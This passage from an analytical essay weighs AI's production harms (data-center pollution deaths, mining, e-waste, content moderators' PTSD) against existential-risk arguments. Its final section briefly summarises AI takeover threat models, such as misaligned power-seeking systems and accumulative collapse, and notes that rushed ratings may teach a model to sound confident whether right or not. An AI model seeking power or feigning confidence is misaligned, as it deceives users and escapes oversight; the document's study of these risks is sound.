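Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated how many people this pollution kills in *Health-Informed Computing* (first released as *The Unpaid Toll* and since updated). For each region of the US grid, they calculated data centers' share of electricity use and assigned them the same share of the power plants' pollution. They added pollution from backup diesel generators, which they assumed emit 10% of what their permits allow. They then used COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency model, to estimate where the pollution goes and how many people it harms.

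| Year | Deaths in the US (range) | Health costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 (320–546) | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, slow growth | 705 (529–880) | $11.7 billion |
| 2028, fast growth | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $20.9 billion |

The fast-growth estimate also includes about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Power plants cause over 90% of the deaths in every row. The figures cover all data centers, including those that do little AI. In 2023 data centers accounted for about 1.3% of the health costs of burning fuel in US power plants, factories and buildings. Households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the average cost. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centers in Virginia.

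The true uncertainty is wider than the ranges in the table. COBRA's pollution data assume the regulations in force in May 2018, and power plants have changed since then. The estimates also give data centers an average share of the pollution, rather than working out which plants would run less if the data centers closed.

A more direct measurement comes from Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines power Colossus 2, a data center owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Mississippi allowed the turbines to run as temporary equipment without ordinary operating permits. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide with readings from the same days and hours in the previous two years. After subtracting changes in the surrounding area, it found that levels within 5 kilometers of the turbines were up by about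 half between April and July 2026. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. The pollution grew as the company added turbines, and it followed the wind. Two nearby power plants could have caused the increase only if they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did.

About 116,000 people live in the area where pollution rose most. Roughly three-quarters of these residents are Black, and two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometers from the turbines.

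Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 deaths a year. A second air-pollution model gives 6.0, and newer research on how deadly the particles are would raise the main estimate to about 8.5. These estimates all leave out the effects of ozone, nitrogen dioxide itself and particles that come straight from the turbines. Other particles take hours to form downwind, so only half the deaths occur within about 150 kilometers, and more than 80% occur outside Mississippi.

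Equipment that uses ammonia to turn nitrogen oxides into harmless nitrogen and water would prevent about 88% of these deaths if the company fitted it to every turbine that lacks it. On a new turbine, the health benefits exceed the cost only after nine or ten years, but Mississippi allowed most of the turbines to stay for about one year. If we counted only that year's benefits, the equipment wouldn't seem worth buying, even though the turbine may run elsewhere for decades.

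Most of the turbines without this equipment are due to leave between March and July 2027, and Qiang and colleagues expect nitrogen dioxide levels to fall clearly when they do. Southaven's air will then have largely recovered, but the same turbines may be polluting another town.

If a foundation ignored this pollution for ten years, the air would be about as easy to clean as it is now. But at the yearly rates in the table, roughly 4,000 to 13,000 more people would have died in the United States.

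### Mines and discarded hardware

Servers contain copper, gold and many other metals, and mining them leaves large heaps of waste rock. A mining company can cover and replant a heap within a few years, but some rock reacts with air and water to make acid, which carries toxic metals into streams. Iron Mountain, a California copper mine that closed in 1963, could keep producing acid for about 3,000 years. A treatment plant removes most of the metals, and a settlement in 2000 set aside more than half a billion dollars for cleanup, but the river downstream will stay clean only as long as someone keeps paying for treatment. New mines can leave similar problems, though Iron Mountain itself has nothing to do with AI. Schön and colleagues conclude that AI's environmental harms fall disproportionately on marginalized communities.

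Because data centers replace their servers every few years, they also throw away a lot of hardware. The Australian Science Media Centre reports that AI hardware could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, about 4% of the world's electronic waste in 2022. Recyclers can recover much of the metal, but less than a quarter of the world's electronic waste goes through documented recycling. Some of the rest goes to places where people burn cables and soak circuit boards in acid, which releases lead and other poisons. A cleanup crew can remove contaminated soil from a small site within months, but a child who has swallowed enough lead may have permanent brain damage.

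Recovery times vary widely:

| Resource | How fast it renews | What does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| River and reservoir water | Days to years, depending on rain | Crops and wildlife that die during a shortage |
| Groundwater | Years to thousands of years | Storage space in compacted clay |
| Air | Days to weeks after the pollution stops | People who have died, and some lasting illness |
| Mined land | Years to decades with restoration, but acid can flow for thousands of years | The original landscape, and any species that lived only there |
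| Soil polluted by electronic waste | Months to years if someone removes the soil | Brain damage from lead |

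## Do data workers recover from the harm their work does?

Many data workers probably recover, but some stay ill for years. An employer can repair most of the damage from low pay or an unfair dismissal by paying what it owes. It can also pay for treatment of a psychological injury, and treatment helps most people who get it. But nearly a quarter of people who develop post-traumatic stress disorder are still ill ten years later. Injured moderators in Kenya say they have no mental health care, years after they stopped work.

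### Training AI and moderating platforms

People who train AI systems outline cars in photographs, rate search results, compare chatbots' answers and write better ones. Content moderators look at posts that users or software have flagged and decide whether to remove them. Most of the medical and legal evidence concerns moderators who worked on Facebook. Moderating Facebook isn't part of making AI, so their injuries mostly aren't production harms in the strict sense. The evidence is still relevant because some AI work exposes people to the same kind of material.

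The best-known example is the labeling for ChatGPT's filter, which OpenAI outsourced to Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. *Time* reported that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Four of them told the magazine that the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the contract months early, in February 2022. At the time, Sama was also providing most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that more than 150 moderators for Meta (Facebook's parent company), ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and OpenAI formed a union in May 2023.

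Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the problem. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares them with moderators because both groups repeatedly review and document disturbing material. Red-teamers also have to invent ways of getting the model to produce it, which may make the work more upsetting or may give them a sense of control that moderators lack.

The evidence from moderators is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens to red-teamers and to people who label abusive material for filters. It is less reliable for workers who only read such material, as Sama's workers did for OpenAI, because reading about a murder may do less damage than watching one. It is almost no guide to the health of people who label street scenes or rate search results, whose complaints are mostly about money.

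### Low pay and lost jobs

The Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% were paid for such time.

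Three unpaid hours a week at $15 an hour comes to $2,340 a year. An employer could estimate what it owed each person and pay it with interest, so this harm is among the easiest to reverse. The survey's results may be biased, because the union wants to organize these workers and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Its sample of 160 people is also small for a large industry. Some workers also valued the flexibility of the job.

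Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage in Kenya, and that Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard in each market. Both claims could be true even if the wages were very low by American standards. Sama has since stopped moderating content for Meta and turned to work such as labeling data for AI. In April 2026 it announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a large contract.

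Even more workers lost their jobs in Barcelona a year earlier, when Meta ended its contract with Telus, a Canadian company that had moderated content for it there since 2018, and Telus dismissed 2,062 people. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that FIST, a minority union, calls the dismissals retaliation and wants a court to cancel them. FIST alleges that more than half of these workers had already taken legal action over pay that depended on the language they worked in. Lawyers for Meta and Telus replied that the reasons for the dismissals were purely economic. The court heard the case in September 2026 but didn't set a date for its decision.

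Back pay or a new contract can largely repair an unfair dismissal if it comes quickly, but in Kenya it has not. A labor court suspended the dismissal of about 185 of Sama's Facebook moderators in 2023 and ordered that they keep their salaries until the case was over. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal declined to uphold that order, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), one of the moderators says the long case has made it harder for her to find a job and support her family. A court could still award her the lost wages, but that would not undo what her family has gone without since 2023.

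### How common is psychological injury?

Moderators may make thousands of decisions in a shift, often in 10 to 30 seconds each. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is based on a survey about how they cope, taken by 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. The survey included the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and the ability to function over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40.

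About 24% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and 34% scored at least 13, a level that often goes with clinical depression. In earlier surveys that recruited moderators anonymously online, these figures were 35% and 48%. Self-selection could explain the difference, since people the job has hurt have more reason to fill in a survey about it. But the newer sample was also younger, mostly in Asia, and had averaged less than two years in the job, compared with more than four in an earlier survey.

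Moderators who came across distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who did so weekly or monthly. This suggests that the content causes some of the harm, although people who are already unwell may also find more of it distressing. But half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

A questionnaire can't diagnose PTSD, and surveying a company's current staff misses anyone who became too ill to stay. Psychiatric assessments of former moderators avoid both problems but have others. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators who were then suing Meta and Sama. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that he classed 81% of those he assessed as having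 severe PTSD. One moderator described cold sweats, nightmares, flashbacks and paranoia. The moderators' lawyers filed the reports in court in December 2024, and Meta declined to comment on them because the case was ongoing.

The 144 were volunteers, but that alone can't explain the result. If 81% had severe PTSD, that is about 117 people, or 63% of all the claimants even if the other 41 were well. A bigger worry is that the claimants stood to gain money from a diagnosis, and Kanyanya gave evidence for their case. Nobody seems to have assessed them before they started the job, so some may already have been ill. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, says the work causes lifelong PTSD in almost everyone who does it, but it is much too early to know that.

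Kanyanya wrote in an affidavit that many of the moderators were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped the work. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* quotes the affidavit.

The evidence from Spain is similar. Marta Vizcaíno, a forensic psychologist who works on moderators' legal cases, has evaluated about 150 people who moderated for Meta or TikTok. In Onda Cero's *Veien fins a 200 vídeos traumàtics al dia* (2026), she reports a great deal of post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression, along with insomnia, migraines and drug use. Their lawyer, Robert Castro, adds that many no longer want to have children after what they have seen. A less partisan figure comes from their employer, Telus, which acknowledged in October 2023 that its absence rate in Barcelona was 19.8%, according to Diario Popular's *Más de 2.000 ex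 moderadores de Meta fueron a juicio*, though people miss work for many reasons.

For a 2025 report on AI data labelers and moderators, the labor rights group Equidem interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. It documented more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health, including PTSD, depression and suicidal thoughts. The true rate could be higher or lower, because these were the workers' own accounts and many people Equidem approached refused to talk, mainly because they had signed nondisclosure agreements.

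All this is good evidence that moderation injures some people, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many recover. Researchers would have to assess a representative group of moderators before they start the job and again several years after they leave, and nobody seems to have done that. The best available estimates of recovery come from research on PTSD in general.

### How long PTSD lasts

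People with PTSD relive what happened in nightmares, flashbacks or unwanted memories. They avoid anything that might remind them of it, they may feel numb or hopeless, and they stay on guard even when they are safe. The symptoms must last more than a month for a diagnosis. Under the American diagnostic manual, events seen only on a screen generally don't count unless the person watched them for work, so moderators can qualify.

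*Recovery from DSM-IV post-traumatic stress disorder* (Rosellini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used interviews from the World Mental Health Surveys, which were conducted in many countries. Among 1,575 people who had had PTSD, 27% recovered within six months, 50% within two years and 77% within ten. Some had received treatment. Participants reported from memory how long their illness had lasted, and the study found signs that people misremembered the slower recoveries.

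People who had witnessed atrocities took much longer to recover. Over the first two years, their odds of recovering in any given month were 0.2 to 0.3 times those of other people. If half of the others recover within two years, 13% to 19% of those who witnessed atrocities would. Moderators may recover faster because they watch atrocities on a screen rather than in person, but they may also see a new one every day for years, which could slow their recovery.

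*Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys* reports that PTSD symptoms last about six years on average, from roughly one year when the trauma was a natural disaster to more than 13 years when it was combat. The average is much longer than the typical case because a minority of people stay ill for a very long time. It also includes people who still have some symptoms but too few for a diagnosis.

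*Remission from Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in adults* (Morina and colleagues, 2014) combined 42 studies of people who had received no specific treatment for PTSD. After an average of 40 months, 44% no longer had it, though the share ranged from 8% to 89% between studies. Among people first assessed more than five months after the trauma, only 37% recovered, probably because natural recovery tends to happen early. *Change in prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Diamond, Airdrie and colleagues) found that recovery levels off after about three months. Kanyanya saw the Kenyan moderators long after that, when those who were going to recover quickly had presumably done so.

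The standard treatment for PTSD is a talking therapy in which patients go back over their memories with a therapist and reconsider the conclusions they have drawn from them, such as that nobody can be trusted. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Nonresponse to Psychological Treatment for PTSD*, Semmlinger, Leithner and colleagues (2024) combined 86 trials with 7,894 participants and found that 39% of patients did not respond to therapy, which in most of the trials meant that they still had PTSD when it ended. The odds of not responding were about a fifth as high with therapy as in the comparison groups without it. Refugees and patients with severe symptoms or depression did worse. Half of the trials had a high risk of bias.

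A more recent review, *Cognitive behavior therapy for mental disorders in adults* (2025), concludes that cognitive behavior therapy is probably effective for PTSD. It also found that 24% of PTSD patients dropped out, and that therapy appears more effective when researchers compare it with a waiting list than with ordinary care.

Results outside trials are often worse. In the English clinics that *How has our primary-care NHS-IAPT provision for PTSD adapted to the pandemic?* evaluated, 40% of patients who finished therapy recovered (198 of 497). *Evaluation of SHAPE cognitive therapy coaching for PTSD and depression symptoms* found better results in a group more like moderators, healthcare workers who faced trauma repeatedly in their jobs. Of the 48 who scored above the threshold for PTSD, 33 recovered and were still well at follow-up. Seven had already recovered during three weeks of monitoring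 before the coaching began, so the coaching can't explain every recovery.

Some people who recover will fall ill again, but it is hard to say how many. Brooks and Greenberg, in *Recurrence of post-traumatic stress disorder*, couldn't combine the existing studies into an estimate because researchers define recurrence in too many different ways.

### An illustration with 1,000 workers

Suppose 1,000 data workers have had PTSD for more than five months. This example illustrates what the general research implies and is not a forecast for any real group.

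If none of them get treatment and they recover at the rate Morina and colleagues found for people first assessed after five months, about 370 will be well after three years or so. If all of them start therapy at an ordinary clinic, 24% drop out and 40% of the rest recover, which gives

1,000 × 0.76 × 0.40 ≈ 300

recoveries by the end of therapy. If therapy works as well as it does in trials, the number is about 610. Suppose also that 37% of those whom therapy didn't help recover by themselves over the next three years.

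| Care | Recover by the end of therapy | Recover later | Still ill after about three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 370 | 630 |
| Ordinary clinic | 300 | 260 | 440 |
| As good as in trials | 610 | 140 | 250 |

The rows with therapy probably overstate later recoveries, because people whom therapy doesn't help tend to have worse cases. The figures also come from different groups of patients, none of whom were moderators. But it is clear enough that good care would help. It could more than halve the number of people still ill after three years, and it would work within months for most of those it helped.

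Treatment would also be cheap. The therapies in Semmlinger and colleagues' trials took about 11 sessions on average. At $150 a session, treating all 1,000 workers would cost around $1.7 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions on data centers.

Someone who accepts step 1 could fairly cite these numbers, since most people with PTSD eventually recover. But the numbers support step 1 only for most injured workers, and only if a recovery that takes years still counts. The average moderator in Spence and DeMarco's survey was under 30, and a person who falls ill at 25 and recovers at 33 has lost much of the time in which people usually start a career and a family. Therapy could have shortened that illness by several years, but only if somebody had paid for it soon enough.

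### What injured workers have received

In the largest known payment to moderators, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a United States lawsuit over psychological injuries, without admitting wrongdoing. Xataka's *Durante años filtraron lo peor de Facebook desde Barcelona* reports that the settlement covered more than 11,000 moderators, for an average of about $4,700 each. Those with a diagnosis could claim more. The money could not itself undo the harm, but it could pay for treatment, and $4,700 would have covered more than 30 sessions at $150 each. There seems to be no public record of how many moderators spent it on therapy or recovered.

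A Kenyan court has ordered treatment for Facebook moderators, but they say they haven't received any. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over working conditions and poor mental health support. Another 183 moderators sued in March 2023, after they lost their jobs. According to a history of the cases by Nothias, a researcher at New York University, the labor court ordered Facebook in June 2023 to provide "medical, psychiatric, and psychological care". Meta agreed to mediation that August, but the talks failed. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, and the court refused in December.

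Much of the delay since then has been over whether Kenyan courts could hear the case. Meta argued that it does no business in Kenya and that Sama, not Meta, employed the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected these arguments in September 2024. The moderators expected rulings in February 2026, but the judge postponed them. In April the court ordered a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination. This was a procedural order that settled none of the moderators' claims, though allAfrica described it as a ruling in their favor. The case was back in court on October 19, 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) stresses that nobody has yet established the allegations as fact.

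In April, about three years after the moderators lost their jobs, one of them told allAfrica, "To date, we have not been receiving any mental health care," and added that most of them were getting worse. Sama has said that it offered its workers unlimited mental health support, and Meta says that its contractors must provide support from trained practitioners on site. These assurances mainly apply to current workers, but PTSD often lasts much longer than a moderator's contract.

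*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, which works on accountability in Africa's technology sector, called for compensation for data workers and investigations of the companies.

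Spanish moderators have had more success in court. In January 2024 a judge ruled that one moderator's psychiatric illness was a work accident. His employer appealed, partly because he had received psychological help as a child, but Spain's Supreme Court made the ruling final in March 2026. The ruling concerned only him, and more than 700 others are demanding €100,000 each from Meta and Telus. N+'s *Familia de Exmoderadora de Contenido en Barcelona Demandará a Meta* reported in October 2026 that their case still had no trial date. A Barcelona court is also investigating a criminal complaint by 29 moderators, one of whom, according to Xataka, had been in psychological treatment for six years.

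Any compensation will come too late for some workers. In October 2026 a 24-year-old woman who had moderated Facebook posts in Barcelona killed herself in France. Telecinco's *La familia de una exmoderadora de Facebook reclamará indemnización a Meta* (2026) reports that she developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 2023, took sick leave and eventually left with a payment of €2,000. Her family plans to seek between €200,000 and €500,000. According to Onda Cero's *Quart suïcidi d'un antic moderador de continguts de Meta*, she had asked the law firm handling the moderators' case for psychological help because her health was getting worse.

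She was the fourth former moderator from the same office known to have died by suicide. Her family's lawyer blames the work, and prosecutors in Lyon are investigating her death. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody seems to have compared the four deaths with the number expected among several thousand young adults over the same years.

### Preventing the injury

Employers can try to make the material less harmful to look at. Meta says its moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which such changes reduced negative feelings without slowing people down. Showing moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks worked less well, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress afterward.

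Savio and colleagues studied a resilience program at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Coaches and mental health professionals taught 311 moderators ways to calm themselves and manage their thoughts during paid time. The researchers measured secondary traumatic stress, which people can develop from other people's trauma, on a scale from 10 to 50. The average was 21.1 in the first three months of the job and 21.2 after about a year, while burnout rose slightly.

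These results are encouraging, but all six researchers work for TaskUs, and the study had no comparison group. Only 131 of the 311 moderators were still in the study at the end. Those who left had started with somewhat higher stress, about 21.8 on average compared with 20.2 for those who stayed, so the people most at risk may have been the most likely to leave. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk, which other companies may not do.

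Counseling at work has a mixed record. At the company Spence and DeMarco surveyed, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was no lower. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. They might not want to tell a counselor paid by their employer that they can no longer do the job. In Barcelona, Vizcaíno complained that the company's psychologists had no special training in trauma. Telus maintained that it provided psychologists and places to rest.

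In 2022, Spanish labor inspectors fined the company €40,985 for failing to protect workers from psychological risks. That was about €20 for each of the roughly 2,000 people it employed in Barcelona the following year, less than the price of a therapy session. The fine therefore gave the company little financial reason to hire trauma specialists. If the 700 moderators win the €100,000 each they are seeking, prevention will look much cheaper by comparison.

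## Can recoverable harms add up to an irrecoverable catastrophe?

Recoverable harms could add up to an irrecoverable catastrophe, but there is little evidence that AI's production harms will. A society might recover from a drought, a banking crisis or a long blackout alone, but not from all three at once. If harms combined in this way, step 2 of the argument from reversibility, which holds that existential catastrophe is not recoverable, would still be true, but giving recoverable harms a low priority would make the catastrophe more likely.

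### What step 2 leaves open

Because step 2 is true by definition, it gives no reason to think that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. A defender needs further premises to show this, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists a common set: some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of these will develop goals that conflict with human goals, some will seek power to achieve those goals, and humans will lose so much power that the result is an existential catastrophe. People can doubt any of these premises. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century is a personal judgment.

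Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, but this definition depends on what "potential" means. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that people overthrow it. The best future is still possible, but it would be odd to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

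Greaves thinks a better definition uses expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*<sub>C</sub> > *α*(*E* − *E*<sub>X</sub>).

Here *E* is the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*<sub>C</sub> is what it would be if *C* happened, and *E*<sub>X</sub> is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The number *α* stands for "a large fraction", and Greaves would accept either 50% or 90%.

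Suppose the future is worth 100, extinction and lasting dictatorship are both worth 0, and overthrowing the dictators would restore the full 100. If people have a 1% chance of overthrowing them, the takeover destroys 99% of the future's expected value, which counts as an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is a 50% or a 90% loss. If the chance is 30%, the takeover destroys 70%, which counts only at the 50% threshold. Permanence therefore comes in degrees, and whether a disaster is existential depends partly on which threshold we choose.

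Step 2 isn't strictly true on this definition, since people could recover from some existential catastrophes. A recoverable harm can also raise the chance of a permanent loss. Suppose a three-year drought brings two nuclear powers closer to war. If the war never comes, the drought will look fully recoverable afterward, even though it carried a small chance of a permanent loss while it lasted.

### Slow routes to collapse

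Most writers on existential risk from AI imagine a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this *decisive* risk and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She models the world as a network of systems, including the economy, politics and the military. AI first causes trouble in one part of the network, and the trouble spreads to others. Problems from different AI systems then make each other worse. For example, a government increases surveillance of its citizens, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance. Each round leaves the network less able to correct itself, until a modest shock can set off failures throughout it.

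Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

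None of this involves production harms. Kasirzadeh mentions the energy that AI training uses when she lists AI's social risks, but it plays no part in her scenario. Related work also concentrates on what AI systems do. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gradual loss of control begins when AI displaces workers, who eventually can't afford basic necessities. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to people's repeated conversations with chatbots. Schön and colleagues come closer by warning that AI's environmental effects could weaken the resilience of societies and ecosystems, but they too focus mainly on AI's use. They base their framework on a literature review and illustrate it with six interviews.

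One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that people fail to recover from them, since the world economy was growing again in 2021.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people organize, protest and change the law. Jedlička expects such resistance to redirect or even reverse some trends, but also thinks conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

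In a paper on how humanity might survive powerful AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a serious accident might persuade people to ban dangerous systems. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replies in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that accumulative risk may produce no such warning, and people can't resist a danger they haven't noticed. For decades before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until reserves were so low that a shock could spread through the whole system.

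If she is right, a long record of recovering from shocks is weaker evidence that people will recover from the next one than it seems to be. But her example also supports the other side, because the world recovered from the 2008 financial crisis and central banks now run stress tests to find out how banks would cope with another shock.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that humanity might survive because AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy it. Vredenburgh replies that technical limits wouldn't remove accumulative risk, because weaker systems could still make institutions fragile if enough institutions depended on AI.

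She adds that caution depends on which choices people consider together. The precautionary principle is, very roughly, to avoid policies that have a significant chance of causing very serious harm. One more AI system adds almost no risk, so the principle allows it, but all AI systems together may add enough risk to justify restraint. Similarly, a regulator who considers gas plants one at a time will never find a reason to stop approving them, because no single plant will destabilize a country.

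### Risk factors

Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for something that makes existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* gives the usual example of a war between great powers, which might lead them to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Rivalry between countries could also tempt them to cut corners on AI safety.

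Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a simple way to think about such factors. People can prevent a disaster, respond before it becomes global, or survive it and rebuild. Humanity goes extinct only if all these defenses fail, so the probability is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that a disaster happens, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global disaster then kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. A risk factor that made each failure 10% more likely would raise *p* by about a third, since 1.1³ ≈ 1.33.

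Ordinary disasters sometimes combine like this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe how a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became too crowded to keep taxiing planes off the runway. Two planes collided there in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

### Two paths from production harms

Production harms might act as risk factors in at least two ways. Carbon emissions could worsen climate change, which could then cause conflict and weaken governments. Companies that rush the people who rate AI's answers could get worse training data and less reliable systems.

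| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers' emissions warm the planet | Well-understood physics | Strong, but the effect is tiny |
| Warming causes conflict and weakens governments | Studies of past conflicts | Moderate, and other causes matter more |
| Conflict and weak governments raise existential risk | Reasoning and reviews of what makes places resilient | Plausible, but not measured |
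| Raters lack time and training | A survey of 160 workers | Moderate |
| Rushed ratings make AI less reliable | Studies of deliberately altered data | Weak for ordinary mistakes |
| Less reliable AI raises existential risk | Reasoning | Speculative |

The IPCC's sixth assessment found that extreme weather has made some existing civil wars slightly worse, but that other causes dominate. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, lists good government and low inequality among the features that help most often. *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear whether environmental damage could plausibly cause extinction. But it argues that a civilization that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources and cooperate better when it faces a threat that could cause extinction.

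*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* includes a diagram with an arrow from the emissions of AI training to climate change. The paper bases this arrow partly on the inflated 2019 estimate for training one language model, and it doesn't estimate the strength of any effect in the diagram.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 6, and the risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000. Suppose that climate change, by causing conflict and weakening governments, also accounts for a tenth of the total. If data centers are responsible for 0.4% of that, in line with their share of emissions, they add

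1/6 × 0.1 × 0.004 ≈ 0.00007,

or about 1 in 15,000. The tenth is invented for the example, and 0.4% is probably too high for now, because much of the warming comes from carbon that other industries emitted long ago.

A risk of 1 in 15,000 would matter if the stakes are as high as Bostrom thinks. A defender who relies on his estimate of future lives therefore can't dismiss the emissions path just because the probability is small. The defender has to show that other work would reduce existential risk more for the same effort.

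Poor working conditions for raters could contribute to a catastrophe more directly, by making AI systems less safe. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of data workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The union concludes that these conditions make AI systems riskier, but it only surveyed workers and didn't test any models.

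Bad data can damage a model. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites a system for recommending drug doses, in which corrupting 8% of the training data changed the dose by more than 75% for half of the patients. But those errors were carefully chosen to show what an attacker could do. Tired raters make more random mistakes, which partly cancel out, and a company can catch many of them by giving the same task to several raters. Mistakes that most raters share are harder to catch. For example, if raters in a hurry tend to prefer answers that sound confident, a model may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

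An unreliable chatbot is far from an existential catastrophe. Poor ratings from human raters might help give a powerful system the wrong goals, but so might careful ratings of the wrong thing. Developers also train models with automatic tests and ratings from other AI systems, which makes human raters' mistakes less important.

In this case the same haste could harm both the workers and the model, even though the harm to the workers doesn't cause the harm to the model. Paying the workers later would compensate them for unpaid time, but it wouldn't correct the ratings. Giving them more time and training now might help with both problems, so a foundation that cared only about existential risk could have a reason to support it.

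### Is it better to work on the catastrophe directly?

A defender of the argument can accept that these paths exist and still think money is better spent elsewhere. If climate change is dangerous because it destabilizes governments, a tonne of carbon from a cement works is as dangerous as a tonne from a data center. More than 99% of emissions come from sources other than data centers, and many of them may be cheaper to cut. The emissions path is therefore a reason to work on climate change in general, not on AI's emissions in particular. Even that reason may be weakening, since Ord (2024) judges in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk from climate change is falling while the risk of nuclear war has risen.

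Even if recoverable harms add up to a larger disaster, humanity would probably recover in most cases. It has survived plagues, world wars and the fall of many empires. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that people live all over the planet, and that some go months without outside contact or have several years of stored food. A disaster that killed most people might still leave enough survivors to rebuild.

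Direct work could also accomplish more. If Ord is right that AI poses a 1 in 10 risk, reducing that risk by a thousandth of its size would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. In the example above, eliminating all data-center emissions would lower it by 1 in 15,000, and would surely cost far more than many research projects.

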